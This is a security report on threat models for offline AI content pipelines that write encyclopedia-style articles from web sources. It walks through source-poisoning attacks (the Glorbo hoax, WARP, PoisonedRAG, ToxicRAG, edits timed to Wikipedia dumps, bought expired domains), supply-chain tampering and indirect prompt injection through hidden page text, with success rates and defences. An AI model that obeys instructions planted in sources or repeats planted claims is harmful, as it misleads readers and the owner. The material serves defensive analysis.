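# Threat models for offline AI content pipelines fed by untrusted source material

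## How an offline AI content pipeline works and who might attack it

An offline AI content pipeline is a chain of programs and language models that writes text from source documents and stores the result before any reader asks for it. "Offline" refers only to this timing. The pipeline still takes most of its material from the internet, days or months before anyone reads the result. A source document is any page, file or post that the pipeline uses as material but did not write.

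The best-known product of such a pipeline is Grokipedia, the machine-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that it had 885,279 entries at launch. By August 2026 its landing page listed more than 6 million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Strangers wrote nearly everything that goes into such a pipeline, including the web pages and most of the software, and each of them has some chance to alter its output.

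The owner of a hypothetical pipeline publishes an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each based on 12 source pages. No two articles share a source page, so the pipeline reads 120,000 distinct pages. One article, about home water filters, draws on four manufacturers' pages, three product reviews, two newspaper stories, a public-health leaflet in PDF, a Wikipedia entry and a Reddit thread.

### From a title to a published page

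The pipeline first chooses its sources. Given a title, a program queries a search engine or a list of approved sites and returns twelve web addresses. Anyone can publish a page that ranks well for "water filter" or add a comment to a page that already does. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the retrieved addresses belonged to platforms where the public writes the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

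In the invented pipeline, that share would mean 20,000 to 28,000 pages, or two or three of every twelve. If those pages were spread randomly across the articles, about nine in ten articles would rely on at least one page that a stranger can edit. These figures are probably too high for an encyclopedia, because Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people seek advice in forums. The share also varies by system. Such platforms made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 per cent in those from OpenAI's equivalent. At 0.4 per cent, the invented pipeline would have fewer than 500 such pages.

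Next, a program fetches the page at each address and saves a snapshot, a stored copy of the source document exactly as the pipeline read it. Whoever controls the page at that moment controls the snapshot. Usually that is the site's owner, but it can be a vandal whose edit lasts an hour, or someone who has just bought the domain name. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how buying domains can compromise training data. A dataset publisher releases a list of addresses, and an attacker buys some of the domains and replaces the pages. A pipeline that picks its addresses in January and fetches them in March gives an attacker the same opportunity. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an outside source can change without notice or a new version number, so the change passes downstream unnoticed unless the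 pipeline records the source's state when acquiring it.

A careful pipeline therefore stores a digest with each snapshot, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. According to NIST's glossary entry *Digital Fingerprint*, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest. Anyone who holds the digest from March can confirm in October that the snapshot is still the same file, but the digest doesn't show whether the page was true in March.

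Snapshots contain menus, scripts and layout code that the writing model does not need, so text extraction turns each web page, PDF or other file into plain text. A page's author has an advantage here, because the extraction program works on the file while a human visitor sees the page as a browser draws it, and the two can differ. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers systems that have a model write from documents found by search, lists a toolkit called PhantomText that hides text at this stage. The extraction program is usually also a dependency, meaning software, a model or a tool that other people made and the pipeline needs to run. Its maintainers, or anyone who takes over their account, can change its output.

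If the twelve pages hold 1,500 words each, the pipeline has 18,000 words on water filters and may well pass on only some of them. Zhang and colleagues document how their three agents select passages. STORM combines all the text and keeps the first 4,000 words, which would discard more than three quarters of it here. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report. Some systems then rank the pieces a second time. These cuts also make an attack harder. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) models an outsider who does not know where the program will split a page and whose planted passage must still work afterwards. People who write pages influence selection by writing to match the topic, and the makers of the ranking model influence it by deciding what counts as a match.

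The pipeline inserts the surviving passages into a prompt template, which holds its reusable instructions, to make one long prompt. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, a small program called a chat template then arranges the messages into the sequence of tokens, or word fragments, that the model expects. The pipeline's owner writes the prompt template, but the chat template ships with the model and comes from whoever uploaded it. Outsiders write most of the prompt. If it contains 400 words of instructions and 4,000 words of passages, they have written ten of every eleven words. The model receives the instructions and passages in one stream, and NIST traces many security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

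Generation turns the prompt into a draft, in one pass or several. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles by making a plan from the selected evidence, writing a draft, and then revising content with weak support. The company that hosts a model can influence this step by changing the model. If the pipeline runs a downloaded model instead, anyone who can replace the model file can also influence this step.

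The draft then goes to a reviewer along with the passages it was based on, and the reviewer approves, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer may be a person or a reviewer model, which is a language model that checks another model's draft before publication. The SourceMinds system ends with a citation audit, which checks that the article stays within the evidence supplied. Such an audit can catch claims that a model invented, but it will pass a lie that was already in the evidence. A reviewer model that receives the source passages also receives whatever an outsider put in them.

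Publication is the last stage. A build service, typically a set of rented machines that run the owner's programs automatically, turns approved text into web pages and copies them to a host, which serves the same stored text to every reader. The Machine Herald, an automated news site, also files a signed provenance record with each article, stating the inputs, steps and system that produced it. An intruder at the build service or the host can alter pages after all the checks have finished.

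### What changes when the text exists before the reader

No user is waiting for the water-filter article, so the pipeline can run checks that would take too long for a chatbot, which has to answer within seconds. At five minutes per article, 10,000 articles need 833 hours of checking, which 50 parallel processes finish in about 17 hours. The owner can also hold back doubtful articles for a person to review, which only delays publication.

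An attacker also has less to steal from readers. NIST describes injected instructions that make a chatbot persuade a user to give their name and then send it to the attacker, and others that leak files the user has uploaded. An offline pipeline has no user present and no private conversation, but it does hold secret keys to its model provider, storage and website.

The attacker also gives up what NIST calls query access, the ability to send a model inputs and see its responses. Someone attacking a chatbot can try fifty wordings in an afternoon, while someone attacking the pipeline has to plant a text and wait for the next edition. The pipeline attacker can still test wordings on a similar model first.

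However, an attack on an offline pipeline can outlast the false source material. Suppose the Reddit thread contains a false comment about one brand of filter on the day of the download, and moderators delete the comment the next morning. A chatbot that runs a new search will soon stop finding it, but it remains in the snapshot and the article. If the article has 1,000 readers a month and the next edition is six months away, the comment reaches 6,000 people.

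Six months is a plausible assumption. Grokipedia lets readers suggest corrections, which its model is supposed to review, and in the first months after launch the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. Around 24 April 2026, decisions stopped. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggestions still in review more than three months later. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt and found no changes to the body text. Silverman (2026) reported in *Briefing* that the site was partly active again by early October. DiResta and Robertson found no attack behind the halt and do not know its cause, but an error that an attacker had planted in March would still have stayed up.

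It is harder to establish how many people read the frozen entries. DiResta and Robertson cite an outside estimate of 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026, and the site's own counter, which shows 83 million views since launch for the Barack Obama entry alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

### Attackers, access and aims

A threat model describes what an owner wants to protect, from whom, and what access those people have. NIST's glossary entry for *threat modeling* defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system, an application or a piece of data. In the invented pipeline, the owner wants to protect the soundness of the articles, the ability to publish on schedule, and the keys. The owner's staff are honest, and the attackers are all outsiders.

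Research on poisoned documents tends to treat fewer parts of the pipeline as open to attack. In *DenialRAG* (2026), the operator controls the search component, the model and the standing instructions, while outside editors and third parties can add to the document store. This fits an attack through a web page, but it assumes that the model and the software are what the operator believes them to be. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) goes a little further and includes breaking into the indexing software as a way to plant a passage.

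Attacks on the pipeline can end in false content, in obeyed instructions or in altered components.

False content means an article repeats a claim someone planted in a source document. Planting the claim is called source poisoning. Every program in the pipeline still works as designed. For example, World of Warcraft players filled a forum with excitement about a made-up feature called Glorbo, and an automated gaming site reported it as news.

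In indirect prompt injection, a model obeys text in a source document as an instruction, although the pipeline supplied that text as source material. For example, a filter manufacturer might hide a line in its product page telling any model to leave out the filter's safety recall. The page need not contain any false claims.

An altered model file, chat template, software package or build service can introduce errors into the articles without the owner's knowledge, even when the source documents contain nothing deceptive.

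Any generated article whose content an attacker has influenced, by whichever route, is a contaminated article.

| What the attacker can write to | Access the attacker needs | Likely aims | Failure | Reach in the invented pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public wiki or forum | A free account | Promotion, disinformation | False content or obeyed instructions | One article per page |
| A site of their own | A domain, new or lapsed, that the source search will find | Promotion, disinformation | False content or obeyed instructions | One article per page |
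| A model hub | An upload account, or a publisher's stolen one | Disinformation on chosen topics, sabotage, theft of credentials | Altered component | Every article the model writes, up to 10,000 |
| A software package | A maintainer's account, or a way into the package's release process | Theft of credentials, sabotage | Altered component | Up to 10,000 articles, and the keys |
| The build service | A break-in or a stolen key | Any of these | Altered component | All 10,000 articles, after review |

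In the table's upper rows, each attack affects only one article because the invented pipeline never uses a page twice. Real pipelines can retrieve the same page repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about products. A forum post can therefore affect more articles than the table suggests, though still far fewer than a tampered model can.

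People already carry out most of these attacks. After a draft of the Zhang study became public, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements acknowledged that bad actors were planting text there to sway AI answers. According to the same study, a single editor on Chinese Wikipedia created hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, which stood for more than a decade. Attackers also target software. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, that carried malicious code that could run on any machine that loaded them (listed in Cesarano and Monperrus). Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that sent them cloud credentials and other keys. Theft of that kind may be the worst case for a publisher, because an attacker who holds the key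 to the website doesn't need to fool a model.

Sabotage looks less promising against an offline pipeline than against a live service. NIST's examples include injected instructions that make a model return nothing or replace letters with lookalike characters. Simple checks before publication would catch both. A saboteur trying to discredit the encyclopedia would do better to spread small errors over many entries.

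### Supply chains and signatures

Altered components have long been a concern in ordinary software, where what needs protecting is usually called the software supply chain. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a standard that grades how far to trust a record of how a file was made, uses the term for the whole process of producing and consuming software. For AI systems, Cesarano and Monperrus define it as all the software components that produce, transform, store and serve what the system handles, from the collection of training data to the final run of the model. They traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects of the kind an AI system uses, then the dependencies of those dependencies, and found 11,508 packages. A content pipeline needs only part of such a stack, but even a tenth of it would be more than a thousand packages, far too many for a small publisher to read through.

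An owner who knows the right digest can reject a file that differs from it, but somebody has to vouch for the digest. Publishers can do this with a digital signature, which they compute over the file with a secret key and which anyone with the matching public key can check. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, a sound signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not keep the data secret. A valid signature on a model file means that the holder of the publisher's key released exactly this file. It does not show whether the publisher trained the model honestly, and reading the file will not settle that either. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish things such as prompt templates, whose behaviour a person can work out from the contents, from trained models, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. Signatures would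 have a similar limit on source material, since a signed forum comment would identify its author without showing that the comment was true.

The table sorts attackers by the part of the pipeline they touch, for a reason Chu (2026) gives in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Lists organised by type of attack, such as "poisoning" or "injection", group together attacks that need defences in different places, so a designer cannot tell from them where to put a control. Chu also argues for a theorem that a control at one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is clearly right for digests and forum posts, but it looks too strong as a general rule for content pipelines, since every attack on an article's content must eventually show up in the article. A reviewer who compares the draft on water filters with its twelve snapshots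 might notice that the safety recall is missing, whether a hidden instruction or a tampered model removed it.

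## False claims planted in source documents

In July 2023 a Reddit user called kaefer_kriegerin noticed that a gaming site seemed to be turning Reddit threads about World of Warcraft into articles. The user started a thread celebrating Glorbo, a made-up new feature. Other players joined in, some adding their own inventions, Klikclac and zoop. The Portal, a blog belonging to the gaming app Z League, soon ran a story on the players' excitement, noting that some worried about Glorbo being overpowered. The story's supposed author had written more than 50 articles in the previous day, according to PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators*.

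In the original post, a Reddit user openly wished for "some major bot operated news websites to publish an article about this". Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* reports that The Portal's story also quoted that sentence. The site added "(Satire)" to the headline and later deleted the story and another based on a second hoax. Engadget inferred from the published material that the site used AI, which Z League had not confirmed.

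The article summarised the thread accurately, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found no error. The thread contained no hidden instruction. Counting the people who vouched for Glorbo would have made the feature look well supported.

### One comment on a page that many questions lead to

The hoaxers knew which forum the site was reading. Other attackers have to find out which pages a pipeline will use, and Zhang and colleagues showed that this is easy for many subjects. They sorted their 176 questions into 11 clusters, each made of rewordings of a few basic questions, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or where to eat Mexican food near Austin. For each page they then calculated its recurrence, which measures how often one agent retrieves that page within a cluster:

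recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

A page's recurrence is the share of a cluster's questions for which an agent retrieved it. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in its cluster, which gives the video a recurrence of 1. A page retrieved for only one of those questions would have a recurrence of 0.09. For each of the three agents, at least ten of the 11 clusters contained a publicly editable page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions.

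In the experiment, the researchers picked their targets from the agents' search logs, which an outsider normally cannot see. An attacker can approximate those logs by typing likely questions into a search engine. If an encyclopedia lists its sources under each article, as it should, the attacker can find targets in those lists without searching.

Zhang and colleagues call their attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. The attacker adds a short recommendation of a product or service to a page with high recurrence. The researchers tested this without posting anything online, using a program between the search engine and the agent that added the text whenever the agent retrieved the target page. The text always promoted something fictitious, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca, so any mention of it in a report had to come from the attack.

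An attack can fail because the agent never receives the planted text, or because the agent receives it and leaves it out of the report. Zhang and colleagues measure the two separately. Exposure is the share of runs in which the agent receives the text, and since no report mentioned the product without exposure,

share of reports that mention the product = exposure × share of exposed runs that mention it

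In the main test, the planted text was about 13 words long and sat at the end of a search snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. The agents often see only the snippet of a Reddit thread because Reddit blocks them from downloading the thread. Co-STORM, a relative of STORM in which several agents hold a discussion, received the planted text in 60.6 per cent of runs and mentioned the product in 50.6 per cent of those, or 30.7 per cent of all reports.

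| Test | Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 words in the snippet of one page | Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| | Mention, if exposed | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| | Mention, all reports | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| About 130 words in full threads, three pages | Exposure | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| | Mention, if exposed | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| | Mention, all reports | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

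The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as a share of all generated reports, but in the results this range applies only to exposed runs. Across all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports named the product.

The second test is closer to the invented pipeline, which saves whole pages. The agents received complete Reddit threads with the planted text at the very end, where a program that shortens long pages is most likely to cut it. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of everything the agent retrieved in a run, yet 30 to 53 per cent of exposed runs still mentioned the product. A 130-word comment would make up 0.7 per cent of the water-filter article's 18,000 words of source text.

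Results varied a lot by subject. A fictitious rival to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance got into every exposed STORM report, while a fictitious cryptocurrency got into none. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the target page. Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities' pages crowd out forums in those searches. Each cluster contributed at most a few dozen runs, so the figures for single subjects are rough. In a later test with 460 questions adapted from online communities about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

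All the attack runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now far behind the best. Stronger models might resist the attacks more often, but that would need testing.

### Three defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues first tried blocking Co-STORM from eight platforms where the public writes the content, including Reddit and Wikipedia, and reran all 176 questions. This completely stops the attack on those platforms. The average run used 10.2 pages instead of 12.5, because the agent did not search for replacements. A grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differ from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

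The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss was only 0.04 points. The researchers argue that their measures are too coarse to detect the loss of first-hand experience, and they may be right. Still, the owner of an encyclopedia could reasonably accept this trade-off for most subjects. The blocklist also misses smaller forums and hacked sites.

The second defence screens the retrieved text. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a passage. Older attacks often produced garbled text with high perplexity. WARP's planted sentences were more fluent than the real comments around them, so the usual filter would throw out genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Even if low perplexity were treated as the warning sign instead, the best of three such detectors would rank a poisoned snippet as more suspicious than a clean one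 only about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A language model can also screen each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this adds 7 to 11 per cent to an agent's model calls if it covers only public platforms, and 33 to 61 per cent if it covers every page, but they did not measure how many planted texts it would catch. The extra calls matter little to an offline pipeline, which could screen its 120,000 pages once per edition. The catch rate is the bigger worry, because a tip for a restaurant that does not exist reads just like a tip for one that does. Checking the claim itself by looking up the restaurant would help more than judging the style of the text.

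The third defence compares the finished report with a clean one. Poisoned reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 for similarity to the clean report on the same question, where 1 means identical, while clean reports on neighbouring questions scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Comparing two clean runs of the same question would have set a baseline that was harder for the attacker to match, but the defence would probably still have failed, because one added sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a 500-word report.

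### Poisoning a fixed collection

Some pipelines search a fixed collection of documents, such as a company archive, instead of the live web. PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, targets these systems. To make the system give a false answer to a question, the attacker adds several documents to the collection. Each contains a passage that matches the question, so that the search finds it, and a passage that supports the false answer.

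*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one document per question but makes that document more persuasive. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. In one example, the planted document states that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued studio contracts give the part to Hugh Grant.

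Lu and colleagues tested four small models on 100 questions from each of three standard collections. The models gave the attacker's answer to 61–91 per cent of the questions. When the researchers used PoisonedRAG instead, limited to one document per question for the comparison, the figure was 22–46 per cent.

The highest figures come from an unrealistic collection of at most 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. The most realistic of the three collections had 9,139 genuine passages, and there the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 per cent of questions. The search returned a planted document for only 66 per cent of questions, which suggests that the models repeated the false story nearly every time the search returned one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers did not check whether the planted document returned for a question was the one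 meant for it.

PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top of the search results more often than ToxicRAG's but changed fewer answers. Explaining why the truth is out of date seems to affect answers more than a high rank does. This is a problem for an encyclopedia, which is supposed to prefer new information to old. If one of the twelve pages on water filters falsely explains that a regulator has withdrawn a safety recall, the other eleven will look outdated.

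### Edits timed to a snapshot

Volunteers often remove false edits to Wikipedia within minutes, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) explains how an attacker can exploit even that short time. Many projects download a dump, a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule, instead of reading the live site. A dump keeps any false edit that was live when the page was copied, so an attacker can time an edit to appear just before then.

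At the time of the study, the English dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, and each went through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. Wikimedia published the starting times. The public edit history also showed which edits had made it into the previous dump and which had come too late, and from this the researchers could work out roughly when the program had reached each article. The prediction for the next dump is then simple:

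expected copying time = start of the new dump + time the program took to reach the article last time

A program that reached the entry on water filters nine hours into the last dump will reach it about nine hours into the next one. On a cautious estimate, an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the right moment on average.

The researchers then examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022, without making any themselves, and found that about 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour. They combined the reversion times with the timing errors and estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would end up in the dump if an attacker tried once on every article. The same method gave a median of 8.2 per cent for Wikipedias in other languages, with a worst case of 25.3 per cent.

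No one could realistically edit every Wikipedia article, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. Those limits matter much less to an attacker who targets one entry, and the attacker can restore the edit after a volunteer removes it.

The dump schedule has since changed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to drop the mid-month dumps and publish a new kind of export alongside the old one. The new export comes from a stored table of page revisions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), so the old formula may not predict its copying times.

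An attacker can still predict Wikimedia's export schedule fairly easily. Wikimedia staff confirm in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* that the accompanying database files now come out once a month, on the 1st. The old system also still produces a file of current articles that many tools depend on. The task entries recommend the new export because it is more stable, and they do not mention poisoning. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the digests that come with the new export's files, but these will match even if a file contains a false edit.

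Outsiders can learn a content pipeline's schedule. In the 2023 study, the researchers also bought expired domains that appeared in lists of training images, and their server logs showed dataset users working through the lists in order. Anyone whose page is among the pipeline's 120,000 could watch it in the same way. Fetching pages in random order on an unannounced date makes the logs less useful to an attacker. For Wikipedia text, customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, can choose when to take a snapshot.

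### When several sources are really one

Requiring several sources for each claim protects against planted claims only if the sources got their information separately. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test for this, based on where each source's support for a claim ultimately comes from, and uses the term "evidence root" for that origin. Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, as do an article and a paraphrase of it. A report and a second analysis that adds its own checking have separate roots.

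Suppose a manufacturer announces that its filter removes 99 per cent of lead, and the figure appears on its website, in two newspaper stories and in a product review. All four pages rely on the manufacturer's announcement, so a false figure would pass a rule that requires three sources. If another reviewer bought the filter and had a laboratory test the water, that review would be an independent source.

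Copying is common in the press. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9 per cent of them to an article in another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample often contained only one of the copies. Of 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 came from a news agency, 40 from papers with the same owner, 22 from syndication and 8 from press releases. Another 27 were false matches, mostly on boilerplate such as login pages.

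Language models are bad at detecting this without help. The same researchers tested four models, all old by now, on false claims about invented people. Each claim was supported by either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 per cent of the claims with one report and 71 per cent with three. Phi4, a somewhat larger one, went from 21 to 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more capable than either, accepted 93 per cent with just one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim when a note explained that the reports were reprints of a single story, but it also rejected true claims that carried the note.

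Simple counting rules do little better. In a simulation where the attacker publishes one false report and ten copies of it, a rule requiring three reports accepted every false claim but only a quarter of the true ones, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. A rule requiring two groups of reports, after a program had grouped the copies, still accepted 57 per cent of the false claims. The program recognises 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, and each copy it misses counts as a new source. The chance that it misses at least one of ten is therefore 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent, and an attacker can raise that chance by making more copies.

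A better method is to group the copies and give the model only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The share of false claims that Phi4 accepted fell from between 57 and 67 per cent to 9 per cent for plain copies, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

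Rewording makes the copies harder to find. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the program that compares text did not recognise a single one. Metales and colleagues therefore also compare names, dates, numbers and quotations:

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks ÷ all items in the later report

A later report with ten such items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. The researchers treat any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74 per cent of the rewrites in which phi4 also added invented details.

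The test does much worse on ordinary journalism. Reporters who rework an agency story or a press release usually add a few facts, and the test recognised only 11 of 63 such pairs. In the water-filter example, it might well count the two newspaper stories as separate sources. It also can't catch an attacker who writes two different pages from scratch, since neither page copies the other. Names inside a page don't count as sources either. A ToxicRAG document can cite fifteen institutions, but the pipeline has to open each institution's own site before counting it as support for the claim.

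A pipeline that requires several independent sources for every claim would delete true claims that have only one. A safety recall, for example, may appear only on the regulator's page for days. It makes more sense to require a second independent source for claims that somebody would profit from, such as claims about a filter's performance, and to accept a regulator's notice of its own recall without one.

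### Allowlists, delays and edit histories

An allowlist restricts the pipeline to approved sites. It stops an attacker who sets up a new domain, and it can exclude forums. For the water-filter article, dropping Reddit and Wikipedia leaves ten pages, four of them from manufacturers. This raises the manufacturers' share of the pages from 33 to 40 per cent and removes the thread where owners complain about leaks.

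Approved sites can also change hands. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined ten large lists of web images and found that expired domains accounted for between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images, with the highest shares in the oldest lists. On the day one new list was released, anyone with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images. At that rate, 120 of the invented pipeline's pages would be for sale. The researchers looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind on two of the lists and found none.

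Storing a digest when a site joins the allowlist would reveal any later change to its content, whether or not the site had a new owner. In 2023, 2.9 million images from one 2018 list were still online, but 1.8 million of them no longer matched their original digests. News and product pages probably change more often than images. Regularly checking whether domains on the allowlist have changed owners is likely to be more useful than storing digests.

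Delay works against false edits that somebody will soon notice. The 2023 study proposed two ways to use it for Wikipedia. The dump program could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for much longer. The researchers estimate that this would protect about 90 per cent of articles, provided that the attacker does not use fresh accounts to restore the edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the hold would reduce the number of false edits in the dump to a fifth.

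Those percentages cover only edits that somebody reverted, so they leave out lies that nobody noticed, which are the kind a careful attacker will write. The delay also holds back good edits, but for an encyclopedia with an edition every six months, waiting a day or even a week makes almost no difference, except for urgent news such as a recall. The owner can let regulators' pages skip the wait, since the public cannot edit them.

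An owner can get much of the same protection without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page with the time of each edit, so the pipeline can ignore any sentence less than a week old. It has to check individual sentences rather than whole pages because a busy page may never go a week without an edit. This rule also discards recent corrections, so an error fixed yesterday would return. Most manufacturers' and newspapers' pages have no public history, so the owner can only compare them with the snapshots from the last edition. Age is also weak evidence that a claim is true. The fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia had stood for more than ten years and would have passed any rule based on age.

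## Hidden instructions in source documents

Counting independent sources or checking edit histories helps an owner judge whether a claim is true. Those controls do little against planted instructions about what the model should write, because such instructions make no claim to check. A model can follow them because it receives the owner's instructions and the outsiders' pages in the same form.

### One sequence of tokens

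Before a model processes a prompt, a program splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in a table, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets this out formally. If s stands for the owner's instructions and u for the untrusted text, the model receives

E(s ‖ u)

where ‖ means that one follows the other and E replaces every token with its embedding. The owner knows which tokens came from outside, but E takes no account of it. The word "omit" has the same embedding in the prompt template as in a manufacturer's product page.

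Chat templates add markers that show where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to respect them. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the intended order of authority from several companies' documents. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and web pages and retrieved documents have no authority. Models learn this order from training but do not apply it reliably.

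*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation for why models follow injected instructions. The researchers put ordinary web text inside different role markers and trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a token. Only the markers varied, so the classifiers could not learn to recognise a role by its writing style. They still identified injected text as the role it imitated, regardless of its actual markers. A model may therefore give a passage on a product page some of an operator's authority if the passage reads like an operator's instruction.

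In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described how a user can type text that overrides an application's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, extended this to text that an application retrieves by itself and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also presents that paper as an extension of such earlier work. Only attacks through retrieved text matter for a content pipeline, since no outsider types into it.

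### From a web page to the prompt

The filter manufacturer's hidden line about the safety recall works only if human visitors don't notice it, text extraction keeps it, and the pipeline selects the passage that contains it. Even then, the model may ignore it.

An attacker can hide instructions in many parts of a web page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Soheil Khodayari and colleagues (2026) collected 15,387 instructions to AI systems from 11,722 pages and recorded each one's location on the page.

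| Place | Instructions found | Does a browser display it? | Does plain-text extraction keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which the server sends ahead of the page | 7,887 | No | No |
| Structured data meant for search engines | 1,996 | No | Usually not |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | No | Usually not |
| Metadata, such as the description for link previews | 221 | No | Usually not |
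| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | Only if the styling allows it | Yes |

The first four places, which browsers never display on the page itself, held 70 per cent of the instructions. Most people who put instructions in ordinary page elements hid the text too, for example with white letters on white, letters one pixel high, or another element on top. When the researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, only 236 of the 4,608 instructions were visible. Styling hid 2,703, and nearly all the rest had disappeared since the archive copied the pages.

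A program that reduces a page to plain text therefore removes most of these instructions by accident. It also discards colours, sizes and positions, so a sentence in white text looks like any other in the output. A manufacturer who wants to reach the pipeline would do better with invisible text in the body of the page than with a comment in its code.

The attacker's next obstacle is getting the document retrieved. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* on 11 standard collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one document containing only an instruction. The search never returned that document among the top five results. Such a search compares the question's embedding with each document's, and a bare command has little in common with a question about medicine or finance.

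The researchers then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction. A program chose the string by trying thousands of combinations, keeping those that brought the document closest to the question, and repeating from there. Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. Finding a string cost as little as 21 cents per question.

An attacker who has to guess the embedding model succeeds less often. Strings tuned on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked only 10 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model, although strings tuned on the OpenAI model worked an average of 74 per cent of the time across the models tested.

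The filter manufacturer faces a lower barrier than this. The hypothetical pipeline finds whole pages through a web search, and the product page already ranks well for its own subject. The only remaining obstacle is that some programs then keep just the passages that best match the topic. An instruction in the middle of a paragraph about filter performance would probably be kept with the rest of the paragraph.

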